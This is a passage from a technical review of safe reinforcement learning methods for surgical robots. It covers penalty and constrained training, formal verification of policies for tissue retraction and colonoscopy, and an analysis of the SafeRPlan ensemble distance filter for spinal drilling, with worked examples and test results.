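*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) compares the epigraph method with fixed penalties. In haptic shared control, a surgeon and a robot push the same instrument at the same time, and their forces add together. In the simulation, the instrument's tip had to follow a straight line to a goal, find its own way round a rigid obstacle, and return to the line. Each attempt lasted at most 1,200 steps, or 20 seconds. The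 policy received six numbers: the tip's distance from the line, its velocity in three directions, its distance from the obstacle, and its progress. It had no direct measurement of the obstacle's direction.

They trained the penalty-based policies with two established algorithms for several learners, MADDPG and rMAPPO, a form of PPO with memory. These policies were penalized for coming within 7.5 mm of the obstacle, and more heavily for touching it. In the epigraph version, h became positive when the clearance fell below 0.5 mm. During training, the surgeon was simulated either by a fixed rule that pulled the tip along the line like a damped spring, or by a second policy that learned together with the robot's.

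The table gives the percentage of time steps that the tip spent within 7.5 mm of the obstacle, followed by the percentage in collision.

| Test | MADDPG | rMAPPO | Epigraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, spring partner | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sphere, learned partner | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Cube, learned partner | 1.2 / 0 | 2.3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Trained on the sphere, tested on a shifted cube | 0 / 0 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 0 / 0 |
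| Hollow cone with holes, spring partner | 0.6 / 0 | 4.3 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |
| Sphere, human operators, after training with spring | 3.7 / 1.9 | 4.1 / 2.1 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Sphere, human operators, after training with learned partner | 1.1 / 0 | 3.7 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0 |

The epigraph policies never collided. MADDPG also avoided the shifted cube, but mainly because it got stuck in front of the cube and covered only 60% of the route. On the hollow cone, where the planned line crossed two separate walls, rMAPPO and the epigraph policies came within about 11 mm of the goal, but none of the three methods got within the required 10 mm.

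The epigraph policies stayed safe by taking a wide detour. On the shifted cube they were within 10 mm of the planned line 3% of the time, compared with 30% for rMAPPO. On the cone their typical deviation was 26 mm, compared with 8 mm for rMAPPO. An instrument in open space has room for such a detour, but a drill in a pedicle with 1.5 mm to spare on each side does not. The results suggest that the epigraph method uses free space well, but they do not show how it would perform where there is hardly any.

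Two people then played the surgeon's part using a haptic device, a pen on a motorised arm. Each made five attempts with each of six policies, 60 in all. The penalty-based policies trained with the spring had avoided all collisions with the sphere in simulation, but with human partners they spent about 2% of their time in collision with it. A surgeon doesn't push the way the spring does, so a policy's safety record can depend on the partner as much as on the anatomy.

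Training with a learned partner was worse in other ways. The MADDPG policy completed 90% of attempts and the rMAPPO policy 70%, while every other policy completed all of them. When both applied a noticeable force, the rMAPPO policy and the operator pushed against each other 99.7% of the time, compared with 26% for the epigraph policy trained with the spring.

The two operators also supplied the movement data for calibrating the device, so they were not independent test subjects. The device could not measure the operators' force, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it from movement. They tested only one trained copy of each policy, and they describe the human trial as evidence of feasibility. They compared the epigraph method only with fixed penalties, so the study gives no direct evidence on whether that method outperforms the Lagrangian method in surgery.

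### Correcting the move, or penalising force

*Learn From Safe Experience* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Safe Experience Reshaping, which moves unsafe actions to the safe side of a learned boundary. When the policy proposes a move that would cross the boundary, the program projects the move onto the boundary's tangent, the flat surface that touches it at that point. If the tool is at the boundary and the proposed move goes 3 mm along it and 1 mm across it, the tool moves only the 3 mm along it. The policy then learns from the corrected move.

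The policy keeps the useful part of a dangerous move, which may explain why the method improved safety without reducing task success. However, the precision of the projection depends on the curvature of the boundary. If the tool touches the outside of a forbidden vessel with a radius of 5 mm, a 3 mm move along the tangent takes it 0.8 mm away from the vessel. Inside a tunnel of the same radius, the same move takes the tool 0.8 mm through the wall. A 0.5 mm step reduces this error to 0.025 mm. A tool in a narrow channel therefore needs short steps or a correction for curvature.

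Many surgical studies still put safety into the reward. In *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels*, Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for mechanical thrombectomy, in which a doctor guides a thin wire and a catheter through the arteries to remove a clot from the brain. They included the force at the wire's tip in the reward and used demonstrations from 12 patient-specific sets of vessels. In simulated vessels new to the policy, it reached the target in 96% of attempts and took 7 seconds on average. The mean force was 0.24 N, below the 1.5 N at which they assumed a vessel may rupture.

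A low mean force suggests that ordinary contact is safe, but it doesn't rule out rupture, which depends on the peak force. A wire that pressed with 0.1 N 95% of the time and 3 N the other 5% would average only 0.245 N. A state-wise constraint of 1.5 N would forbid the 3 N force, while a penalty on force would only discourage it.

### Checking every input in a region

These methods probably make a policy safer. A developer can test how safe it is by running it many times in the simulator, but each run covers only one sequence of situations. Formal verification is a mathematical analysis of the trained network that can prove a statement about every input in a region, including inputs that no test run produced.

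The statement, called a property, specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the network's outputs must satisfy throughout that region. For a drill, a property could be "whenever the distance to the canal is between 0 and 1 mm, the score for withdrawing is higher than the score for advancing". The verifier then computes bounds on the outputs. A network is a chain of simple operations, so the verifier can use the range of each input to work out the range of each neuron in the first layer, use these ranges to bound the second layer, and continue to the outputs.

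Bounds of this kind are often too wide to show which action scores higher. Let x be the distance to the canal in millimetres, and suppose a very simple network scores advancing as x and withdrawing as x + 0.3. Withdrawing always scores 0.3 higher. But over the whole region, the score for advancing ranges from 0 to 1 and the score for withdrawing ranges from 0.3 to 1.3. These ranges overlap, so the verifier can't use them to prove that withdrawing always scores higher.

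Splitting the region solves this. Between 0 and 0.25 mm, advancing scores at most 0.25 and withdrawing at least 0.3, which proves the property for that quarter. The same method proves it for the other three quarters, and so for the whole region. If the network instead scored withdrawing as a constant 0.6, repeated splitting would show that advancing scores higher whenever x is above 0.6. The property would then fail in 40% of the region, and this percentage is called the *violation rate*.

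Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Cutting each of 16 inputs in half once gives 65,536 pieces. For a network like SafeRPlan's, with 200,000 input cells, the number of pieces would have about 60,000 digits. Verifiers save work by splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive, but the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. The surgical studies that used verification therefore gave their networks very few inputs.

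### Tissue retraction in 2021

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a simulated early step in removing a kidney tumour. In this step, an instrument grasps the fat over the kidney and lifts it to expose the tumour. The network's inputs were the positions of the instrument and the target, the distance between them, and whether the gripper was open. Along each axis, the instrument could move 0.5 mm either way or stay still.

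Pore and colleagues trained one policy with PPO alone and a second with a fixed penalty for leaving a safe workspace or touching an organ. Because the penalty was fixed, training the second policy involved no Lagrange multiplier. They then checked both policies against eleven properties, each concerning one boundary of the workspace during the approach or the lift.

The average violation rate was 27.02% without the penalty and 3.07% with it. The two policies exposed the tumour about equally well, scoring 0.42 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

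The safer policy's violation rate averaged 3.07% across the eleven properties. It was zero for nine of them, 9.4% for another, and 24.4% for the boundary on the side of the spinal column, where a collision could do serious damage.

Partial safety training can have unpredictable effects. Halfway through training, the policy with the penalty had an average violation rate of 39%, worse than the finished policy without one. Another policy, trained with only three of the properties, satisfied those three perfectly but violated a different property across 100% of its region, compared with 30% for the policy with no safety training. Pore and colleagues suspect that optimising for some limits pushed the instrument towards others.

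The violation rate measures the share of the input region where the policy chooses unsafe moves. Pore and colleagues call it an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but that isn't true in general, because a robot doesn't visit all parts of the region equally often. If 3% of the region is unsafe and the robot spends half its time there, it will choose unsafe moves half the time. Pore and colleagues also recorded the inputs in 1,000 simulated attempts and found that the policy rarely encountered the unsafe ones. That record is as important to a surgeon as the violation rate.

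### Colonoscopy in 2023

The same research group next used verification to choose among policies in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023). They simulated the tip of a robotic endoscope travelling through the colon at 3 mm per second. The policy could steer up, down, left or right, or go straight. They reduced each camera image to a four-by-four grid of brightness values, so the network had only 16 inputs, which made verification feasible.

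Training used both ordinary PPO and the Lagrangian version. The cost was 1 for every time step in which the tip touched the wall, and the budget was 500. This budget allows a great deal of contact, though one long collision can use up much of it. Average cost fell below 500 after about 300 attempts with the Lagrangian method but stayed above 500 with ordinary PPO.

The endoscope's light makes a nearby wall look bright, so Corsi and colleagues wrote four properties of the form "if the upper edge of the image is very bright, do not steer up". They ran training 5,000 times from different random starting points and kept the 300 policies per method that reached the end of the colon most reliably with the fewest collisions. The verifier then searched for an input that would make a policy violate a property, and the policy failed if there was even one.

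| Result | PPO (300 policies) | Lagrangian PPO (300 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Steer up towards a bright upper edge | 300 | 221 |
| Steer down towards a bright lower edge | 246 | 198 |
| Steer left towards a bright left edge | 80 | 53 |
| Steer right towards a bright right edge | 167 | 161 |
| Satisfy all four properties | 0 | 3 |

Constrained training brought a modest improvement, but a negligible one for the right edge. Of the 300 best policies it produced, 99% failed at least one property. Policies from both methods still reached the end of every colon model in all attempts, so success in the simulator did not reveal these faults. One policy steered safely for one image and dangerously for another that differed by 0.18 in a single brightness value.

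Each of the three policies selected from the 300 has a safety proof that holds no matter how many others failed. Choosing them by test score would have been less reliable, because the best of 300 scores usually owes something to chance. Safety also did not make navigation worse. One of the three verified policies took a shorter route than the ordinary PPO policy on three of the four colon models.

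Pore and colleagues planned to run the verifier during operation to block unsafe moves, and Corsi and colleagues later planned to extend their work to real robots and varying light. Verification was still rare in the field in 2026, according to the count by Shahid and colleagues.

### What a proof does not cover

A proof applies only to the inputs stated in the property. The colonoscopy properties treat brightness from 0 to 0.6 as free space and from 0.8 to 1 as a nearby wall. If the upper edge of an image has a brightness of 0.7, neither range covers it, so a verified policy may still steer towards that edge. Each property also covers only a single action. The property for an upper wall forbids steering up, but it doesn't prevent the policy from turning down and hitting the opposite wall a second later.

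The property may also describe the danger poorly. Brightness is a proxy for distance to the wall, and fluid, a polyp or a dim lamp can make it unreliable. If a wall is close but looks dark, the policy can satisfy all four properties and still perforate the colon. Verification would not detect this, because it examines only the network and uses no information about the patient.

Errors in the anatomy model have the same effect. Pore and colleagues assumed the positions of the organs and the tumour were known from scans taken before the operation. If an organ has shifted by 5 mm since the scan, an instrument that never leaves its verified workspace may still touch it. The proof also assumes the instrument carries out each movement exactly as commanded.

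Drilling in the spine presents a more basic difficulty for verification. A surgeon would want the drill never to advance when the canal or another no-go zone is within its next step. Verifying this would require a description of every possible image in which a no-go zone is that close. SafeRPlan's images are not enough to determine this, because the same visible surface can hide different anatomy.

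## How does a distance-based filter decide which moves to block?

SafeRPlan's filter works without such a proof. At each step, it estimates how many millimetres the drill can still advance before it reaches an unsafe state, subtracts an allowance for error, and withdraws the drill if no distance is left.

### From an image to a distance

The safe distance is the shortest movement along the drill's axis that would reach an unsafe state. The simulator can find this distance for any drill position by sliding the virtual drill forward through the complete anatomy until the safety test fails. In the operating room, a neural network has to predict the distance from the partial image alone.

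The network starts with an encoder that uses three-dimensional convolutions. A convolution moves a small window through the observed block of cells and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a ridge of bone produces the same response wherever it lies. Further layers combine these responses into larger patterns and reduce the whole block to a much shorter list of numbers. Five small networks, called heads, each estimate the safe distance from this list. Together the heads form an ensemble, with each one trained on a different sample of the training data.

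In situations that are common in the training data, it hardly matters which examples a head received, so the five estimates are close together. In rare situations it matters more, and the estimates spread out. The filter uses this spread as a measure of possible error. It computes the mean m and the standard deviation σ of the five estimates and applies one rule:

withdraw the drill if m − λσ < 0, and otherwise carry out the policy's move.

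The caution factor λ sets how many standard deviations the filter subtracts, and m − λσ is the cautious estimate of the safe distance.

Predicting a distance gives the network more to learn from than predicting whether a state is safe. A drill 30 mm from danger and one 0.5 mm from danger both have a cost of zero, but their safe distances differ by 29.5 mm. The network can therefore learn even from attempts without a breach.

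The filter measures distance only along the drill's axis because the simulated drill cannot move sideways or rotate once it is in bone. Measuring the distance to the nearest danger in any direction would work badly in a pedicle. A 7 mm drill in a 10 mm pedicle has only 1.5 mm on each side, so a filter that required 2 mm of clearance in every direction would never let it enter.

### Training without the filter

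The filter is off while the policy trains, because the policy has to enter unsafe states sometimes to learn to withdraw from them. The filter would also keep the drill away from the boundary, leaving few training examples where the heads most need to be accurate. Early in training, poor distance estimates could make the filter withdraw the drill so often that the policy never reached bone.

Ao and colleagues cite two papers that instead keep the filter on during both training and deployment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for mobile robots, with a penalty when the policy chooses an unsafe action. The other paper is *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020). A robot that learns by moving around in the real world needs this protection from the start, and its policy also learns which moves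 the filter will reject. A policy trained without the filter hasn't learned this, so it may propose the same rejected move repeatedly.

### Five estimates and a caution factor of 2

Suppose the drill is in cancellous bone and the heads estimate 3.0, 2.4, 3.4, 2.0 and 2.7 mm. Their mean is 2.7 mm. They differ from it by 0.3, −0.3, 0.7, −0.7 and 0 mm, so

σ = √((0.09 + 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0) / 5) = 0.48 mm.

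With λ = 2, the cautious estimate is 2.7 − 0.96 = 1.74 mm. This is above zero, so the rule in the SafeRPlan preprint permits the policy's move.

With five heads, λ = 2 guarantees that the cautious estimate is at or below the lowest head's estimate. Suppose one head is x below the mean. The other four must then be x above it in total, so their squared differences from the mean add up to at least x²/4. Therefore σ² is at least (x² + x²/4)/5 = x²/4, and x is at most 2σ. In the example, the lowest head's estimate is 2.0 mm and the cautious estimate is 0.26 mm lower.

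The rule is therefore at least as pessimistic as relying on the worst of the five. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), by As, Usmanova and colleagues, two of whom later worked on SafeRPlan, uses a worst-case rule of this kind to train policies. The program learns several models of the environment, all plausible given the data so far, and estimates the policy's expected cost under each. The highest estimate must stay within the budget. The program also uses the highest estimate for reward, which is the optimistic choice, because a policy that is pessimistic about everything may explore too little. SafeRPlan's filter works after training, when exploration is over, so it needs only the pessimistic rule.

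As and colleagues explicitly assume that the true environment is among the plausible models. The corresponding assumption for the filter is that the true safe distance is at least m − λσ.

### The step is longer than the estimate

Even if this assumption holds, the rule doesn't guarantee that the next move is safe. The cautious estimate in the example is 1.74 mm, but a forward step in cancellous bone is 2 mm. If the cautious estimate is correct, the drill ends up 0.26 mm past the boundary on average. Motion noise, typically a little over 0.2 mm, would shorten the step enough to prevent this only about one time in nine. If the mean estimate of 2.7 mm is correct, the drill stops 0.7 mm short of the boundary and is almost certainly safe.

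The rule compares the cautious estimate with zero, which would be enough only if the drill stayed still. The table shows what happens at different levels of disagreement when λ = 2, the mean is correct and the policy proposes a 2 mm advance.

| Mean | σ | Cautious estimate | Filter's decision | Position after the move, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 mm | 0.48 mm | 1.74 mm | permit | 0.7 mm before the boundary |
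| 1.5 mm | 0.9 mm | −0.3 mm | withdraw | farther from the boundary |
| 1.5 mm | 0.48 mm | 0.54 mm | permit | 0.5 mm past the boundary |
| 0.5 mm | 0.1 mm | 0.3 mm | permit | 1.5 mm past the boundary |

The worst breach occurs in the row where the heads agree most closely. Under this rule, more accurate heads can make the filter less safe, because the spread between them provides the only margin. Heads that always predicted the exact distance would have no spread, and the filter would permit every advance until the drill reached the boundary. It might not block an advance even then, because the cautious estimate from perfect heads never falls below zero unless the training data record distances past the boundary as negative.

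The missing margin follows from the length of the move. Let D be the true safe distance, s the planned step and w the motion error. An advance stays safe if s + w < D. If D is at least m − λσ, this is certain whenever

m − λσ > s + w_max,

where w_max is the largest possible error. The simulator's noise has a Gaussian component, so there is no largest error. For such noise, Selim and colleagues suggest using a range that contains the error with a chosen probability. An allowance of 0.5 mm is enough for about 99% of 2 mm advances, and 0.7 mm for about 99.9%.

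With the smaller allowance, the threshold becomes 2.5 mm instead of zero, so the filter blocks the advance in the example. If the spread stays the same, the drill may advance only when the mean is above 3.46 mm.

The threshold also has to depend on the tissue, because even without noise it must exceed the forward step, which is 1 mm in cortical bone and 4 mm in soft tissue. A developer who wants to drill closer to the boundary can shorten the steps near it. With 0.5 mm steps and the same allowance for noise, the threshold falls to 1 mm.

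Selim and colleagues' filter accounts for the length of a move by computing a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at each step of a planned sequence of moves, given limits on the noise. For a drill advancing 2 mm with an error of up to 0.5 mm, the reachable set would extend 2.5 mm ahead of its starting position. If the set overlaps an obstacle, the filter tries to adjust the plan, and if that fails, the robot brakes. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* uses the same kind of check, allows for the robot's error in following its path, and requires every plan to end in a stop.

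However, Selim and colleagues assume accurate perception and leave perception errors to future work, and a drill guided by ultrasound has no accurate map of the dangers ahead. A reachable set accounts for the length of the step but needs a known distance. SafeRPlan's filter allows for uncertainty in the distance but leaves out the step. Comparing m − λσ with s + w_max accounts for both the uncertainty and the step.

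### Advancing and withdrawing in a loop

If the true distance in the example is 2.7 mm, the advance leaves 0.7 mm. Suppose the heads then average 0.7 mm and still have a spread of 0.48 mm. The cautious estimate is −0.26 mm, so the filter withdraws the drill by 2 mm, back to about where it started. The policy has no memory, so it is likely to propose the same advance again. The drill can keep moving back and forth until the attempt ends.

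Each round also risks a breach. The filter withdraws the drill only if the heads' mean is below 0.96 mm, and about one time in nine, motion noise leaves the drill farther from the boundary than that. The rule then permits another 2 mm advance, which takes the drill about 1 mm past the boundary. The probability of a breach within five rounds is therefore about 45%, assuming that the heads' mean is accurate and that the policy always proposes to advance. A policy that has learned to stop near the boundary would be safer and would rely less on the filter.

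A higher threshold alone would prevent these breaches but not the loop. With a threshold of 2.5 mm and the same spread, a drill 4 mm from the boundary may advance to 2 mm, where the filter withdraws it again. To stop the loop, the filter needs separate thresholds for advancing and withdrawing. It could forbid an advance when the cautious estimate is below 2.5 mm but force a withdrawal only when that estimate is below zero. At 2 mm the cautious estimate is 1.04 mm, so the drill could stay there.

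The filter could also store earlier estimates. As long as the drill stays on the same axis, the boundary is at the same depth in the bone. If the drill is 38 mm deep and the cautious estimate of the remaining distance is 1.74 mm, the filter could set a limit of 39.74 mm for the rest of that hole, lowering it only if a later estimate gives a smaller depth. But the lowest of many noisy estimates is often too low, so the drill would tend to stop early.

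### When the heads agree and are wrong

The margin works only if the true distance is at least m − λσ. The spread between heads shows how much the estimate depends on which training examples each head received, but it does not show errors common to all five. The heads share the encoder, the simulator and the same few patients, so if the encoder loses an image detail, none of them can recover it.

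Hidden anatomy causes all five heads to make the same error, even with unlimited training data. In the earlier example, the patients' vertebrae look the same from behind, but 95% have room for a 50 mm hole and 5% for only 45 mm. When the drill is 44 mm deep, the safe distance is 6 mm in most patients and 1 mm in the rest. Networks that predict a number usually learn by minimising the squared error, so they predict the average, here 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.75 mm. With enough data, all five heads give almost exactly this answer. The filter therefore permits a 2 mm advance even with the 2.5 mm threshold, and the drill breaks through in one patient in twenty. A larger λ hardly helps, because it multiplies the spread between the heads, which is close to zero.

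Heads trained to predict a low percentile of the distance would handle this case better. At least 99% of patients with this image have 1 mm or more available. A filter that used 1 mm as its limit would stop the drill in time, but the hole would be shallower for everyone else.

The coarse image creates a similar problem. Its cells are 5 mm wide, so a 2 mm advance may change only a few of them, and two positions with very different safe distances can look almost the same. A curved bone surface crosses the cells at many points, which gives the network some information about smaller shifts, but the error of a few millimetres in the reconstructed surface obscures part of that information.

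*Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery* (2025) describes a controller that separately models two kinds of measurement error, random noise that averages out to zero and an offset that can lie anywhere within a fixed range. An error shared by all the heads is like the offset, since averaging more heads does not reduce it. A developer would have to find its range another way, for example by comparing predictions with the true distances in patients left out of training.

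Even the random part of the error is hard to estimate from five values. If the heads' estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution, the spread in the example could come from a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.3 mm to more than 1.5 mm. If it were 1.5 mm, the cautious estimate would be −0.3 mm and the filter would withdraw the drill.

### Is withdrawal always safe?

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares methods in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one. One of them, Black-box Simplex, guarantees safety only if the trusted controller can recover from every safe state. In SafeRPlan's simulator, withdrawing the drill should meet this condition, because a straight drill that moves back along its own axis passes only through space it already occupied and so cannot touch anything new inside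 the body. If every permitted advance also ends in a safe state, the drill stays safe for the whole attempt.

Withdrawing the drill may do more harm in a patient. If the drill has punctured a vessel, it may be partly plugging the hole, and pulling it out could increase the bleeding. Drilling the same hole repeatedly could also widen it and leave the screw less bone to grip. SafeRPlan's cost includes neither effect.

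Another possible fallback is to hand control back to the surgeon. Shahid and colleagues describe a suturing system that does this when uncertainty, estimated with an ensemble of policies, exceeds a set threshold. SafeRPlan's filter can permit a move even when the heads disagree widely, as long as the mean is high enough. If the heads estimated 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mm, the mean would be 30 mm and σ 14.1 mm. The cautious estimate would be 1.7 mm, about the same as in the earlier example, so the filter would permit the move. The surgeon should probably look at the image before that move is made. A handover requires a surgeon who is paying attention and a drill that can safely stay where it is in the meantime.

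### Movement to the side

In soft tissue, the simulated drill can still move sideways and turn. A single 0.6° turn moves the drill by 0.5 mm at 50 mm from the pivot. A drill lying alongside a nerve may have 20 mm of free space ahead and still hit the nerve when it turns. The filter would allow the turn because it uses only the distance ahead.

In a real operation, the drill can also skid or bend in bone. The 2025 controller has a separate requirement for this that limits any sideways breach to less than 2 mm. *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery* notes that this limit depends on the shape of the bone and is hard to express in a formula. A virtual fixture like the one Koszulinski and colleagues built could hold the drill near its planned axis and leave only the depth to a learned filter, but their robot's position error of up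 to 3.3 mm exceeds the 1.5 mm clearance in the pedicle example.

Sideways errors also affect the safe distance, especially when the drill runs almost parallel to a wall. Suppose the drill's edge is 0.2 mm from the canal wall and approaches it at 5°. It reaches the wall after travelling 0.2 / sin 5° = 2.3 mm. If the gap is 0.7 mm instead, it reaches the wall after 8 mm. A sideways error of 0.5 mm therefore changes the safe distance by almost 6 mm, about six times the 0.96 mm that the filter subtracted in the example.

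## How well did the distance filter work in spine-drilling tests?

In theory, the filter has two weaknesses: its rule ignores the length of the next step, and its five heads can make the same error. Ao and colleagues ran their trained policies in the simulator with and without the filter to measure how often the drill reached an unsafe state.

### Five people, 25 vertebrae

The tests in the 2023 preprint used the five adults whose scans had supplied the simulator's anatomy. They differ in sex, age and body mass index, and are named Duke, Glenn, Ella, Jeduk and Fats in the dataset. The tests included five lumbar vertebrae from each person, L1 to L5. Planners at the team's hospital had marked an expert path for every vertebra, and these paths were the gold standard.

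In one set of tests, a policy trained and drilled on the same person's simulated anatomy. In the other, it trained on four people's anatomies and drilled on the fifth person's, and the simulator stretched or shrank the training anatomies by up to 10% along each axis to add variety. Each policy made 200 attempts from random starting positions above randomly chosen vertebrae. The safe rate is the share of attempts in which the drill never entered an unsafe state. Depth is the average length of cancellous bone along the drill's path.

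On familiar anatomy, the results were as follows:

| Person | Safe rate without filter | Safe rate with filter | Depth without filter (mm) | Depth with filter (mm) | Expert plan (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 89.0% | 100% | 51.9 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Glenn | 100% | 100% | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| Ella | 37.5% | 100% | 51.7 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Jeduk | 96.0% | 100% | 53.6 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Fats | 99.5% | 100% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
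| Mean | 84.4% | 100% | 50.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 |

With the filter on, all 1,000 attempts were safe. Without it, 156 were unsafe, and 125 of those were in Ella, whose policy drilled 3.5 mm deeper than the expert plan on average. The filter made Ella's drilling 6.5 mm shallower but Glenn's only 0.1 mm shallower, which is appropriate because Glenn's policy was already safe without it.

The filter did better in these tests than its rule alone would suggest. The heads may have happened to disagree enough near the front of the vertebra to provide a margin. The bone also helps, because the drill must pass through the cortical wall before it breaks out, and it slows to 1 mm steps there.

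The filtered policies reached 91% of the expert depth on average, ranging from 85% in Duke to 98% in Glenn. They damaged a third more muscle than the expert paths did, which Ao and colleagues attribute to the simulator's motion noise.

These results apply to patients who have a scan before surgery. Software would have to label the anatomy in the scan, and a policy would then train on that one patient for about ten hours. The planner could work without registration in the operating room, but it would still need the earlier scan.

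### What 200 safe attempts establish

A policy can complete 200 attempts safely and still carry some risk. If each attempt has a probability p of a violation, the chance that all 200 are safe is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. A policy with a 1% violation rate would therefore pass the test about 13% of the time. A policy with a rate above about 1.5% would pass less than 5% of the time, so 1.5% is called the 95% upper bound on the violation rate.

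Together, the five policies made 1,000 attempts without a violation, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on their average violation rate, though any one policy could have a higher rate than the average. Lowering the bound for a single policy to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a violation, a number that can easily be run in a simulator.

The 200 attempts differ in starting position, vertebra and random noise, but they all use one person's spine, tissue that doesn't deform, and errors of the size the simulator was set to produce. The bound applies only under those conditions, so running more attempts would not make the result apply to more patients.

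The 100% figure also applies only to the preprint's definition of safety. Ao and colleagues did not grade these paths on the Gertzbein-Robbins scale, so the figure cannot be compared with Akre and colleagues' finding that 96.8% of screws in real patients were grade A or B.

### Drilling in a person the policy has never trained on

The results were much worse when the policy had to drill in the person left out of training:

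| Person | Safe rate without filter | Safe rate with filter | Depth without filter (mm) | Depth with filter (mm) | Expert plan (mm) | Filtered depth as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 71.5% | 98.5% | 52.4 | 36.6 | 52.7 | 69% |
| Glenn | 79.5% | 90.0% | 51.4 | 30.9 | 50.4 | 61% |
| Ella | 27.0% | 92.0% | 46.1 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 68% |
| Jeduk | 92.0% | 95.5% | 56.2 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 80% |
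| Fats | 24.5% | 100% | 36.3 | 23.7 | 49.5 | 48% |
| Mean | 58.9% | 95.2% | 48.5 | 33.7 | 51.3 | 66% |

The filter reduced unsafe attempts from 411 to 48 per 1,000, a drop of 88%. But the average depth also fell, from 95% of the expert plan to 66%, and a screw in a shallower hole has less bone to grip.

A safe rate therefore means little without the drilling depth, because a drill that never touched the patient would score 100%. In Fats, the filtered policy scored 100% but drilled less than half as deep on average as the expert plan. Every hole could have stopped about halfway, or some attempts could have reached full depth while others never entered the bone. Some attempts may indeed have missed the bone, because the drill has to cross the muscle to reach it, and muscle damage averaged slightly less with the filter (29.5 mm) than on the expert path (31.3 mm).

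Glenn's results are the most worrying. The filter reduced drilling depth by 20.5 mm, more than in anyone else, yet 20 of 200 attempts were still unsafe, compared with 41 without the filter. In Fats, it reduced depth by 12.6 mm and eliminated all 151 unsafe attempts. The filter was evidently very cautious in Glenn, but often not when caution was needed. Disagreement between the heads seems to have been a poor predictor of danger in his case.

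The policy aimed about as accurately on unfamiliar anatomy, where its paths differed from the expert ones by 8.6° and 4.4 mm at the entry point, as on familiar anatomy, where they differed by 8.4° and 4.7 mm. It could apply what it had learned about entry point and angle to a new person, but not what it had learned about depth. This is plausible for a planner that observes only the rear surface of the vertebra, and Ao and colleagues also attribute the problem to the vertebra's hidden shape.

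The preprint compares the filter only with no filter. A much simpler rule, such as stopping every hole 15 mm earlier than the policy would, would reduce drilling depth by about as much on average. That rule might prevent fewer breaches, because the filter can stop earlier in some vertebrae than in others, but without that comparison nobody can tell how much the learned distance estimate contributes.

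In the abstract, Ao and colleagues write that the filter provides "the capability to guarantee safe actions". With 48 unsafe attempts in 1,000, the filter did not guarantee safety in the ordinary sense of the word. They also report that the method achieved 90% of the expert depth while satisfying the safety requirements, which is true only on familiar anatomy. In the text, they say the filtered safe rates on unfamiliar anatomy were above 90%, although Glenn's is exactly 90.0%. The abstract of the journal version replaces "guarantee" with "ensure", which is nearly as strong a claim.

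A patient's risk also adds up over several screws, and fusing two vertebrae usually takes four. With a 4.8% risk per screw, the chance that all four holes are safe is 0.952⁴, or 82%, if the risks are independent. The risks are probably related, because all four holes are in the same spine. In that case, fewer patients would be harmed, but those with unusual anatomy could be harmed more than once.

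The 95.2% rate is also an imprecise estimate for the next patient. It is an average over five people whose individual rates vary so much that a rough 95% interval for the average runs from 90% to 100%. Running 2,000 attempts per person would hardly narrow the interval.

### Planning from imperfect ultrasound

Real ultrasound reconstructions have missing patches, false patches and whole areas at the wrong height, which are larger faults than the preprint's random errors at single points. Ao and colleagues added these faults to the training images for the journal version, published in *Medical Image Analysis*. The program picks random points on the bone surface, draws an irregular polygon around each one and changes the surface inside it. It can also thin out the surface points. Training on many random distortions is called domain randomisation, and it is meant to make a real image look like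 one more variation.

To check whether the distortions were realistic, the researchers compared real reconstructions of two vertebrae with 100 randomly distorted versions of each bone. For each vertebra, at least one version had a distribution of points similar to that of the real reconstruction. This shows that the method can produce realistic distortions, but not how often it does.

A policy learns more slowly from such poor images, so training has two stages. First, a teacher policy learns to drill using the undistorted surface. A student policy then learns from distorted surfaces. An extra term in the student's training pulls its encoder's representation of the image towards the teacher's, so the student learns to extract the same information despite the distortion. The two-stage training made learning faster and improved the final result, and for some of the five people the student performed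 almost as well as the teacher.

Ao and colleagues tightened the test so that it also rejected plans that protruded too far to the side. According to a reposted copy of the article, the full method achieved safe rates of 98% to 100% and drilled to more than 90% of the expert plan's depth. They again tested each policy on the person it had trained on, so the test covers new image faults but not new anatomy. The filter on its own again raised the safe rate and reduced the depth.

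The journal version also compares SafeRPlan with conventional planning, which the preprint does not. The conventional method registers the patient's earlier scan to the ultrasound surface and follows the expert path. SafeRPlan had safe rates more than 5% higher and drilled slightly less deep. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to registration making the two surfaces fit as closely as possible, which can still put the path through the spinal canal if the remaining error is in that direction. SafeRPlan is trained directly to avoid that outcome. Its paths deviated more from the expert ones but were not worse as a result, because some pedicles are narrow in one direction and wide in the other, which leaves several acceptable paths.

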